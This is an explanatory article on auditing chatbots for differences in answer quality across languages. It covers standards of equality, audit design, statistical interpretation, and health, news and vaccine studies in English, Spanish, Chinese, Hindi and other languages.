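# Testing whether chatbots serve speakers of different languages equally

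## What a language audit of a chatbot measures

Chatbots built on large language models answer questions in dozens of languages, but the same question can get a more useful answer in one language than in another. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot in English whether she can vote by mail in her state. It says yes and gives her the last day to request a ballot, a link to the request form and a warning that the county rejects envelopes without a signature. Her neighbour asks the same question in Spanish. The chatbot says yes and tells him that the county mails ballots to voters who request one. Both answers are true, but the neighbour still does not know when to apply or that he must sign the envelope, and he could lose his vote. This example is hypothetical but realistic. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found that Spanish answers to American voters' questions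 often got the main point right but left out the details voters needed to act on it.

A language audit tests whether a chatbot serves people equally well in different languages. The auditor writes matched prompts, which are meant to ask the same question in several languages. The auditor sends them to the chatbot and scores the answers by hand or with an AI grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. One language, usually English, is the reference language, and the others are comparison languages. The language gap is the score in the reference language minus the score in a comparison language. If 85 percent of the English answers and 75 percent of the Spanish answers are complete and correct, the gap is 10 percentage points.

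Such a gap can cause what researchers call quality-of-service harm, which arises when a system works less well for some people than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, lists it as one of five types of harm. It differs from allocative harm, where a system withholds something like a loan or a job, and from representational harm, where a system stereotypes or demeans a group. The review describes three forms of quality-of-service harm, which are alienation, extra labour, and loss of the service or its benefits. Much of its evidence comes from speech recognition. One study it cites found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and users told researchers that they changed how they talked so the software would understand them. The Spanish-speaking voter might likewise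 retype his question in English, or give up on a tool that seems made for someone else. An audit that scores single answers measures the lost benefit fairly well but mostly misses the extra labour and alienation.

The method is much older than chatbots. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers organised surveys of race relations that community members carried out themselves. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which real people went looking for homes, and these documented widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. Social scientists later used written applications, and in one well-known study they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four invented résumés that varied the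 signals of the applicant's race. Computer programs known as sock puppets now impersonate the users of online platforms in much the same way. A language audit also tries to change one thing and hold the rest constant. As in the earlier audits, this is difficult, because a name on a résumé can suggest class as well as race, and a translated question can differ from the original in more than its language.

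### Three standards of equality

"Equally well" has at least three meanings, and an auditor who has not chosen between them cannot say whether a chatbot has passed.

Under a parity standard, the chatbot must score as well in the comparison language as in English. A 2011 Welsh law set a standard of this kind by establishing that public bodies should treat Welsh "no less favourably" than English. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025) applies that principle to AI and encourages organisations to test any system in Welsh before they deploy it. The best reason for parity is that it entitles speakers of the smaller language to the same quality as the majority, including future improvements, without anyone having to decide what level of quality is enough.

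A weakness of parity as a standard is that a product can reach it by getting worse. A chatbot that scores 70 in both English and Spanish meets the standard, while one that scores 90 in English and 80 in Spanish does not, even though it serves speakers of both languages better. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, accept equal accuracy as a long-term goal but warn that insisting on it can lead people to pick a model with lower accuracy overall. Researchers sort languages into resource tiers by how much digital text and data exists for them, and *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) raises the practical objection that equal outcomes are hard to achieve while those resources remain so unequal.

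A minimum standard instead requires the score in every language to clear a fixed line. The argument for it is that voters need answers good enough to vote with, and equally bad answers in English don't help them. Choudhury and Deshpande favour a related rule, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, of choosing the model with the highest score in its worst-served language. That rule picks the chatbot with 90 and 80 over the one with 70 and 70. But it only ranks systems and never fails one. If safe use requires 85, neither chatbot passes the minimum standard. Unlike parity, a minimum standard ignores gaps between languages that clear the line, so a chatbot that scored 99 in English and 86 in Spanish would pass with the line at 85.

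The third possibility is a suitability standard, which requires an answer that fits the user's circumstances even if it differs from the English one. Canadian law tends toward this standard. The Government of Canada's *Analytical Grid (Substantive Equality)*, a guide written after a 2009 Supreme Court ruling, separates formal equality (identical services in English and French) from substantive equality (services of the same quality, adapted where the minority's needs differ). Its example is a workshop for job seekers. If a region's French-speaking minority needs more help with basic literacy and lives further apart, the same classroom course in French is not an equal service, and the government should change the content or put the course online. The reason to want this from a chatbot is that people ask questions to get something done, and what they have to do may differ. *Do LLMs Really Lack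 Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that models forced to treat groups identically may make serious factual errors.

The danger is stereotyping, because a question in Spanish does not show that the person asking is an immigrant, poor, or unable to read English. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on identical treatment, but it also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is itself discrimination.

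The two neighbours' answers can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose an auditor scores each answer against a list of ten points, and the English answer covers nine and the Spanish answer seven. If the pass mark is six, the pair meets the minimum standard but fails parity. The company then changes its chatbot so that the Spanish answer is a faithful translation of the English one. Both answers now cover nine points, so the pair also passes on parity. But the translation fails on suitability because it doesn't mention the county's Spanish ballots or Spanish helpline, which the English answer left out because the English speaker didn't need them.

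A language gap on its own measures only parity, and no single standard is right for every question. The Canadian guide exempts passports, a one-time transaction with an individual, from any duty to adapt the service. A filing deadline seems similar because the date is the same for everybody, so parity and a minimum are enough. Advice on finding work or managing an illness is closer to the workshop. Under the guide, officials providing such services should consult the minority if they do not know its needs, which is roughly what the community surveys of the 1940s did. Few auditors could write a fair list of points without doing the same.

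### Which system, and which users

The auditor also has to decide whether to send the prompts to the bare model (a model audit) or to the product the public uses (a product audit). Developers reach the bare model through an application programming interface (API), a channel built for software. The product adds hidden instructions from the company (the system prompt), web search, filters and sometimes a memory of past chats.

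Model audits are quicker and cheaper, so they are common. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) objects that the API is not what chatbot users encounter. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by sending identical prompts through the API and the chat interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They opened a fresh chat for every question and submitted each pair of requests within seconds. Across nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, with differences ranging from 1.9 to 4.6 points by system. Adding publicly circulated versions of the system prompts to the API requests reduced the average gap, regardless of direction, only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Some of the gap may come from companies running slightly different models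 in the two places, which outsiders cannot check.

A uniform loss of 3.4 points would not affect a language audit, because it would lower the English and Spanish scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Auditing the bare model gives the wrong language gap only if the product treats some languages worse than the model does. Wang and colleagues did not test for that, but the Welsh Language Commissioner describes a case that a model audit would largely miss. Many models already process Welsh to a high standard, yet some companies restrict its use in their products, and some chatbots on platforms such as WhatsApp reply in Welsh at first and then tell the user that they do not support the language.

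An outside auditor without the time to question the real product by hand can build a copy of it by extracting the system prompt and giving it to the same underlying model. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) say that an auditor who does this should know the model and the prompt, and should check the copy against a small sample of real conversations. A copy lacks the product's other parts. For example, the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo uses a calculator for arithmetic, so an auditor would learn nothing about the tutor from a copy's arithmetic mistakes. Harvey and colleagues typed their questions into the real app for their own audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

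An audit's results also depend on the settings used. When the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's face recognition software had matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, it had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Amazon replied that the test should have used 99 percent, the threshold it recommended for police work. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing systems as people actually use them, which for a chatbot usually means the free version with its default settings.

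People who write to a chatbot in Spanish and people who write to it in English as a second language are different groups, though one person may belong to both, so an audit of one group may not represent the other. To study second-language English, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency, from very poor to excellent, and gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). Each one-point rise in a feature of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, on a four-point scale was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The effect of each feature is small, but a weak writer is usually weak in several. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, gathered prompts from 124 people and found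 that non-native speakers received worse answers, and that these got worse still when the model detected, or was told in the prompt, that the writer was not a native speaker.

An audit that finds a 10-point gap between English and Spanish has compared Spanish prompts with fluent English ones. A Spanish speaker who switches to less fluent English may recover only part of those 10 points, or none, so an auditor can't conclude from the gap alone that Spanish speakers should switch to English.

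### Reading a table of results

Audits rarely vary language alone. Each thing the auditor varies is called a factor, and its possible values are called levels. The invented results below have two factors, language (English and Spanish) and topic (registration and mail voting). Each figure is the share of 100 answers that were complete and correct.

| Topic | English | Spanish | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
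| Registration | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Mail voting | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| Average | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

This audit has a factorial design, which means it tests every combination of levels. Each combination is called a cell, and this design has four, one of which is Spanish answers on mail voting. The overall gap is the language gap averaged over all levels of the other factors, which is 10 points here. A factor-level gap is the language gap at one level of another factor, so it is 4 points for registration and 16 for mail voting. The 12-point difference between those two gaps is the interaction, which shows that the size of the language gap depends on the topic. Mail voting is harder in English too, but that alone would not produce an interaction. If Spanish answers had scored 80 on registration and 70 on mail voting, the gap would be 10 points on each topic and the interaction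 would be zero.

The overall gap weights both topics equally, but real users may ask about one more than the other. If three-quarters of their questions were about mail voting, the average gap would be 13 points.

Interactions occur in real data and can reverse a ranking. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4 percent through the API and 88.3 percent in the chat interface, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.3 and 89.0 percent, so Haiku ranked above Sonnet only in the chat interface. The API advantage was 4.1 points for Sonnet and minus 1.7 for Haiku, an interaction of 5.8 points.

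### How far to trust a gap

A different hundred questions would have given somewhat different percentages. The same questions might too on another day, because chatbots vary their answers. Four statistical ideas help separate a real gap from luck. The figures below are calculated from the invented table, assuming that answers are independent.

The p-value is the probability that an audit of this size would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the chatbot served both languages equally. For the overall gap of 10 points, it is about 0.01. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that there is no gap. It also doesn't indicate whether a gap is large enough to matter.

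A confidence interval is more useful for that purpose. It gives a range of values for the true gap that fit the data reasonably well. If the audit were repeated many times and a 95 percent interval calculated each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true gap. Here the interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the chatbot very probably serves Spanish speakers worse, but the difference could be trivial or severe. For registration alone, the gap is 4 points and the interval runs from about −5 to 13. That range includes both zero and a gap that would worry any election official, so it would be a mistake to report that the chatbot treats the two languages alike on registration.

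Statistical power is the probability that an audit will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. If the true gap on registration is 4 points, an audit with 100 answers in each language would find a significant difference about one time in seven. Reaching the customary 80 percent would take roughly 1,000 answers per language. Harvey and colleagues recommend calculating power before collecting any answers, because an audit that finds no gap may just have been too small to detect one.

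An auditor who checks ten topics separately, each at the 0.05 threshold, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if the chatbot treats both languages alike on all ten. An omnibus test addresses this problem of many comparisons by checking the whole set once for any difference between groups. The best-known example is analysis of variance (ANOVA). A significant result means that at least one group differs from the others, and the auditor needs further tests to find out which.

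## Choosing comparison languages: health and news audits in four and seven languages

Headlines about language audits tend to give one figure for everyone who does not write in English, even though an auditor who compares English with Spanish learns nothing about Hindi. Two audits, one of health answers and one of news, show how much that figure depends on the languages tested.

### Health answers in four languages

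In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) used a method they called XLingEval to test whether GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, answered health questions as well in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi as in English. A news release from their university, Georgia Tech, *Chatbots Are Poor Multilingual Healthcare Consultants, Study Finds*, gives two reasons for choosing these languages. They are the most widely spoken after English, so any gap would affect a great many people. The two lead authors had also noticed that chatbots did badly in their own native languages. Because the study looked where they already suspected a gap, its results are a poor guide to languages in general.

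The 2,070 questions came from three English collections. The largest had 1,134 questions based on articles from a health website, another had 246 based on pages linked to the US National Institutes of Health, and the third had 690, mostly about drugs, that members of the public had sent to a government health site. Each question came with an answer from a medical source. The researchers translated the collections by machine and had people check the result.

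The researchers measured correctness, consistency and verifiability. For correctness, GPT-3.5 answered each question, then graded its own answer by comparing it with the expert's and choosing one of four labels: more comprehensive and appropriate than the expert's, less so, neither similar nor contradictory, or contradictory. The scale had no label for an answer as good as the expert's, and the best label probably favoured long answers. The table gives the total counts across the three collections.

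| Language | Answers with the best label | Answers contradicting the expert | Human agreement with the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7% | 11 | 94% |
| Spanish | 79.8% | 29 | 95% |
| Chinese | 77.2% | 66 | 78% |
| Hindi | 54.3% | 111 | 84% |

The language gaps are about 10 percentage points for Spanish, 12 for Chinese and 35 for Hindi. The paper reports an average decrease of 18 percent, but its counts show that this figure is in percentage points, averaged over three languages and three collections. No language has a gap close to 18, and the average for Spanish and Chinese alone would have been 10.

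The last column of the table comes from medical experts who reviewed 103 of the grader's labels in each language. The team found three reviewers for each English and Spanish answer, two for Chinese and one for Hindi. The reviewers rejected 22 percent of the Chinese labels, which is more than the Chinese gap, so harsh grading could account for all of that gap. In Hindi, about 14 points of the gap would remain even if every disputed Hindi label was too harsh and every disputed English label too generous.

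To measure consistency, the researchers asked each question ten times in each language and compared the answers within each language. The four languages differed on every measure of similarity in an ANOVA, which tests for any difference among groups. The researchers then compared each pair of languages with Tukey's test, which limits false alarms across all the pairs. On one collection, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, English and Spanish did not differ significantly on any of six measures, while every other pair differed on all six. At a high setting, English and Spanish also differed on four of the six. Overlap in two-word sequences was about half as great among the Hindi answers as among the English ones, but Hindi scored only 3 percent lower on a measure of overall meaning, so a Hindi speaker who asked twice would mostly have read the same advice in different words.

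The verifiability test measured how well GPT-3.5 could judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.92 in English and 0.87 in Spanish on the largest collection of questions, but 0.68 in Chinese and 0.62 in Hindi. Auditing only Spanish would have shown a modest problem with correctness and almost none with the other measures.

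### Health comparisons in 2026

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and newer models have closed most of the gap in accuracy between English and Chinese. In May 2025, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the public versions of eleven chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries prevent urinary infections, for *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*. The chatbots answered 95.3 percent correctly in English and 93.8 percent in Chinese. If the answers are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gap runs from just below zero to 3 points, well below the 12-point gap of 2023. The paper also reports that language had no significant effect, with a coefficient of 0.00. This is weaker evidence, because the regression used ChatGLM as its baseline and the coefficient therefore describes only that chatbot.

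A chatbot can answer a yes-or-no question correctly and still leave out what the patient should do next. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test. Six flagship models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 36 patient questions in English and Chinese about a disease that destroys the hip joint, and two orthopaedic specialists scored the answers. The median score for clinical accuracy was 5 out of 5 for every model in both languages, but scores for how easily a patient could act on the answers differed. ChatGPT and Claude scored lower on this in Chinese than in English, while Gemini scored higher. The specialists also found minor safety omissions in 8 of the 216 English answers and 16 of the 216 Chinese ones. ChatGPT and Claude each had one omission in English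 and five in Chinese. These counts are too small to rule out chance, but the omissions resemble the missing details that de la Fuente and colleagues found in Spanish election answers.

Larger gaps remain in other languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical multiple-choice and reasoning tasks in English and eight other languages, and average accuracy was lower in all eight than in English. The gap was between 2.1 and 3.8 points for German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 for Japanese, Chinese and Thai, and largest for Swahili and Zulu. Commercial models held up best across languages, which may partly explain why *HealMed*'s 6.5-point gap for Chinese is wider than the one Wu and colleagues found among public chatbots. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that the gap between English and Arabic widened as the tasks became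 more complex.

### News answers in seven languages

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of ten chatbots on February 7, 2025. Its analysts asked the chatbots in seven languages about false claims then in the news. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) defines the failure rate as the share of answers that repeated the false claim or gave no real response. The rates below come from the company's press release, *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025). The language gap here is the failure rate in the comparison language minus the rate in English, so a positive gap still means worse service than in English.

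| Language | Failure rate | Language gap |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0% | 12.0 points |
| Chinese | 51.3% | 8.3 points |
| Spanish | 48.0% | 5.0 points |
| German | 43.3% | 0.3 points |
| English | 43.0% | reference |
| Italian | 38.7% | −4.3 points |
| French | 34.3% | −8.7 points |

The choice of comparison language can change an audit's conclusion. In this audit, chatbots spread misinformation more readily in Russian than in English, equally readily in German, and less readily in French. The press release opens by stating that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English, but the average gap across all six comparison languages is 2 points.

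The rates are consistent with 300 answers per language, 30 from each chatbot. On that assumption, an omnibus test across the seven languages gives a p-value below 0.0001, so the languages almost certainly differ. However, the 2-point average gap has a confidence interval from about −4 to 8. The two results are compatible because chatbots failed at different rates in different languages, and English was near the middle. These figures understate the uncertainty, because many of the answers concern the same few claims.

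NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots favour whatever content is most plentiful in a language, reliable or not, and that state media supply much of it in Russian and Chinese. If so, a chatbot may do worse in Russian than in English because it understands Russian less well, because it reads worse sources, or both. Statisticians call this confounding, because the two possible causes change together and their effects can't be separated using the audit's data.

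Later evidence favours the explanation based on sources. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of eleven chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China users. When prompted as an ordinary user might prompt them, the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. The assistant made by the French company Mistral replied in English that there was no credible evidence of such a petition, but in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. The chatbots also cited the Chinese sites of the Russian outlet Sputnik nine times in Mandarin, but never cited Sputnik in English.

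Chatbots can also do worse in English than in another language. Euronews (2025) describes a test by the French newspaper Les Echos in which Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France and its president 58 percent of the time in English and 31 percent in French. Better coverage of France in the French press might explain that result, but weak command of French cannot. Sources may not fully explain the differences between languages, since three of the eleven chatbots that Lin and Blachez tested, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English than in Mandarin. NewsGuard also licenses its source ratings to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the view that sources are the problem.

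An auditor could separate the two causes by giving the chatbot the same set of articles, translated into each language, and turning off its web search. Any gap that remained would come from how the model handles the language. The company needs to know which cause is responsible, because training a model on more Russian text will not help if the text is propaganda.

### Grounds for choosing a language

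Auditors most often choose languages by number of speakers. According to Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages*, fewer than 20 percent of people speak English, about 14 percent speak Mandarin, and about 8 percent each speak Spanish and Hindi. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) assembled data in 20 languages, enough to represent about 87 percent of the world's population, and tested 56 models in 12 of them. Choosing languages this way shows how many people a gap could harm, but the worst gaps may be in languages with too few speakers to be included.

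World totals are also of little use to a county election office or a hospital, which should start from the people it serves. Records of what users type can be a misleading guide to the languages those people speak. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) sampled 600 conversations from a public collection of chats with language models, gathered through a site where people compare chatbots. English made up 76.3 percent of the conversations, but English speakers are an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. For Chinese, the figures were 1.8 percent and 19.4 percent. Hindi speakers are about 4.8 percent of internet users, so a proportional sample would have had 29 conversations in Hindi, but this one had only one.

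Such a site attracts enthusiasts, and people in China have their own chatbots, so these shares do not describe chatbot use in general. Nor does the single Hindi conversation show that Hindi speakers avoid AI. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, recruited speakers of five languages online. Most of the Hindi group lived in India, and at least 64 percent of each language group used AI every day. People who take paid online surveys are not typical either, but both findings would make sense if many Hindi speakers write to chatbots in English. Some will prefer English, which is common in Indian education and office work, and others may have tried Hindi and given up. An auditor who drops Hindi because few people use it may therefore be excluding a language that people avoid because the chatbot handles it badly. Census figures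 or a short survey of users can guard against that mistake. If most of the Hindi speakers a service reaches write in English, the auditor should also test English as they write it.

The law may determine some of the languages an auditor tests. In the United States, Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires some election offices to provide ballots and voting information in a minority language. This applies where more than 10,000 voting-age citizens, or more than 5 percent of all voting-age citizens, belong to one language group and have limited English, and the group's illiteracy rate is above the national average. The requirement covers only Spanish, Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native languages. An auditor who follows the statute will test Spanish, and in some counties Vietnamese or Navajo, but never Arabic, Russian or Haitian Creole, however many voters speak them.

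Rules for other federal services have become looser. Executive Order 13166, issued in 2000, required federal agencies to make their services accessible to people with limited English. President Trump revoked it in March 2025 in the order that made English the official language of the United States, though the new order lets agencies keep offering services in other languages. It left in place Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by national origin in programmes that receive federal money. These rules apply to public bodies and the programmes they fund, so they matter for a chatbot mainly when such a body uses one to serve the public. Auditors can use a list of languages drawn from the law to check whether an office is meeting its duty, but not to find out which speakers need help most.

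Languages can also be chosen on technical grounds, by resource tier, which is how much text is available in each language. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, and some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have very few. Picking one language from each tier tests whether service declines as text becomes scarce, but one language cannot represent its whole tier. *HealMed* classed Thai as a lower-resource language along with Swahili and Zulu, yet results in Thai were as good as those in Japanese and Chinese.

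Script and language family matter because a model trained mostly on English may transfer more of what it learns to languages that resemble English. Jin suggested to Scientific American that GPT-3.5 did comparatively well in Spanish because its words and syntax are similar to those of English. Another reason is that models process text in fragments called tokens, and the study of Arabic medical tasks found that the models' tokens broke Arabic medical text into many small pieces. An audit of Spanish, French and German covers three related languages in the Latin alphabet and cannot show how a chatbot performs outside that group. Adding Hindi does not isolate the cause of a difference, because Hindi, though distantly related to English, differs from it in both script and the amount of text available. Adding Vietnamese would help to separate script from family, since it uses the Latin alphabet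 but belongs to another family. Comparing Hindi with Urdu would separate them better, since the two are close to a single spoken language written in two scripts.

### A second strong language and a second English run

If an audit finds a 20-point gap between English and Hindi, some of it may come from the translation of the questions or from graders who are stricter outside English. A second well-resourced language, such as German, serves as a control for these problems. If German goes through the same translation and grading and its gap with English is 5 points, about 15 of the 20 points need an explanation specific to Hindi. If German's gap is also 20 points, the auditor should check the translations and grading before attributing the Hindi gap to the chatbot's performance in Hindi.

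The control language has to be strong in the subject of the audit as well as in general. Chinese has enormous amounts of digital text and would be a reasonable control for arithmetic, but a bad one for news about Taiwan. In NewsGuard's seven-language audit, the failure rate in German was within half a percentage point of the rate in English, which is evidence that translating the prompts did not by itself raise it.

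The other control is a repeat run in English. The auditor sends the same English questions again, has the graders score both sets of answers without knowing which is which, and subtracts one score from the other. The difference measures how much scores vary when the language stays the same. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a failure rate of 62 percent, up from 44 percent in the previous audit. That 18-point rise is larger than any language gap in the table above. It is not a pure measure of chance, because NewsGuard tests new false claims each month and companies update their chatbots between audits. Still, it means the ranking of the seven languages might have changed with another month's claims.

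Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) used both controls in a German hospital study, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, though they did not describe the second language as one. In October 2024 they asked four chatbots, in English and German, whether 100 elderly patients needed different drug doses because of weak kidneys. They repeated every question eight days later, for 1,600 answers in total. Scores were up to 4.8 points out of 100 higher in English, equivalent to one mark on the original 21-mark scale. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two runs. On this task, then, answers in German, a well-resourced language, scored only slightly lower than answers in English. An audit that added Turkish or Arabic for the hospital's other patients could have used that small gap as a baseline.

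Repeating the same prompt still underestimates ordinary variation, because two English speakers rarely phrase a question alike. *REALITYTEST* collected questions from fluent speakers of five languages and measured how often models admitted to being AI. In written chats, phrasing accounted for 26 percent of the variation in the results, the choice of model for 18 percent, and language for at most 3 percent. Language might matter more in another task. But translating a prompt into Spanish always rewords it too, so an auditor can run a reworded English version to measure the effect of rewording alone. If rewording lowers the English score by 6 points, a Spanish score 7 points below the original English score is weak evidence of a problem with Spanish.

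### More languages or more questions

Adding a language to an audit takes time and money, which usually means asking fewer questions. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) chose to cover more languages in *Sources of Truth*. In June and July 2026, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview about mental health and recorded the sources each answer cited. They had 20 questions in English, three of which volunteers translated into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. The three questions were about how doctors diagnose depression, where to turn with suicidal thoughts, and which sources of information to trust.

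One benefit of auditing seven languages was that it exposed failures specific to particular pairs of product and language. ChatGPT cited no sources in 33 percent of its Twi answers and 23 percent of its Japanese ones, and Google cited none in 30 percent of its Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in all seven languages. An audit of English and Spanish would have missed these failures, and one that compared English only with low-resource languages would have caught only those in Twi.

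The three shared questions give only a narrow view of each language. On those questions, English answers cited an average of 12.3 sources and answers in the other languages 9.2, a difference of 3.1. The English average over all 20 questions was about 18, because questions about medication drew an average of 44 sources. Nguyen and colleagues rightly compared only the shared questions. Comparing the full English average with the other languages would have given a difference of about 9, nearly three times as large, because the English set contained different questions. Even the correct comparison doesn't cover medication in Hindi or Twi, since nobody asked about it in those languages.

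Each language still has 90 answers, which sounds like plenty. They came from three questions, three products, two versions of the prompt and five repeats. Repeating a question shows how much a product's answers to that question vary. It does not show whether the gap would be the same for other questions. Take an audit that scores answers in percent, and let *Q* be the number of questions and *R* the number of answers to each question in each language. Let *g* be the standard deviation of the true gap from one question to the next, and *e* the standard deviation of the random error in a single pair of answers. The standard error of the average gap, which is the typical size of its error, is then

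√(*g*²/*Q* + *e*²/(*QR*)).

More repeats shrink only the second term. If *g* is 12 points, three questions leave a standard error of at least 7 points however often the auditor repeats them. Fifteen questions can bring it down to about 3. Nguyen and colleagues could have collected the same 90 answers per language by asking fifteen questions once each instead of three questions five times. They would have learned less about how answers vary between attempts, and they would have needed 90 translations instead of 18. They relied on volunteers and could not have managed the extra translations.

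*HealMed* could cover nine languages with large sets of questions because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers. Cao and colleagues needed specialists to read every answer and covered only two languages. When people must do the marking, a sensible compromise is to work in two stages. The auditor first asks a few questions in many languages, then asks many questions in the two or three languages where service seems worst, together with English and a control such as German. The second stage needs new questions and new answers because a language that came last in a small first round probably scored low partly by chance, so its first score is likely to exaggerate the gap.

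## Vaccination answers in English and Spanish: measures that disagree

The gap an audit finds between a chatbot's answers in two languages can depend on which quality the audit measures. *Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC* (Joshi, Ha and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers about childhood vaccines in English and Spanish. The answers scored almost the same in both languages for accuracy and understandability, but the Spanish answers scored far better for readability.

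In this small, early audit, the researchers took 16 frequently asked questions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes in English and Spanish, and put each one to GPT-4 three times in each language. They scored the 96 resulting answers and the CDC's own 32. They used OpenAI's API, so this was a model audit, although the paper is mainly concerned with ordinary users who type a plain question. The team's previous study, *ChatGPT and Vaccine Hesitancy* (2024), had collected one-word replies to a vaccine survey, which were most hesitant in English and least hesitant in Spanish. This audit collected full answers, which are closer to what a parent would read.

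| Average score | CDC, English | CDC, Spanish | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (1 = none, 3 = high) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Understandability (out of 100) | 95.7 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 48.1 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 69.6 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 12.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 7.9 |

The CDC's answers provide a human-written baseline. ChatGPT's Spanish answers scored 27 points higher for readability than its English ones, and the CDC's answers showed the same gap. The cause is therefore probably something the two sources share, such as the languages themselves or the way the researchers measured readability. Without the baseline, an auditor might conclude that the model writes simpler Spanish than English. The baseline also shows what a parent could have read instead of asking the chatbot. It is a modest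 standard, because the CDC's English answers average a twelfth-grade reading level and the American Medical Association recommends sixth grade for patients.

### Accuracy scores near the ceiling

Two bilingual students rated every text for misinformation. Of their 256 ratings, 253 were "none" and three were "some". All three were for ChatGPT answers, two in English and one in Spanish, judging by the averages in the table. Scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish a chatbot that serves both languages equally from one that would fail Spanish speakers on harder questions. These questions were probably easy for GPT-4, because the CDC's answers were already online in both languages and may well have been in its training data. The scale also didn't measure omissions. An answer that leaves out a deadline contains no misinformation, so the scale would have missed most of what de la Fuente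 and colleagues found wrong with Spanish election answers.

The students agreed on 98 percent of the accuracy ratings, yet their kappa was −0.01. Kappa is a common measure of agreement that tries to remove the part due to chance. If *o* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of −0.01 is consistent with one student flagging two of the 128 texts for misinformation and the other flagging a different one. Two people assigning the same numbers of flags at random would agree on 97.68 percent of the texts on average. The students agreed on 125 texts, or 97.66 percent, which is slightly less than chance, so kappa is just below zero.

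Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In an example from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases, but all 90 fall in the same category and kappa is −0.05. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators judged whether each of 57 medical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and the evaluators' agreement was 84 percent, but kappa was 0.04. The paper recommends another coefficient, AC1, which was 0.88 for the same ratings. For the vaccine texts, AC1 would be about 0.98.

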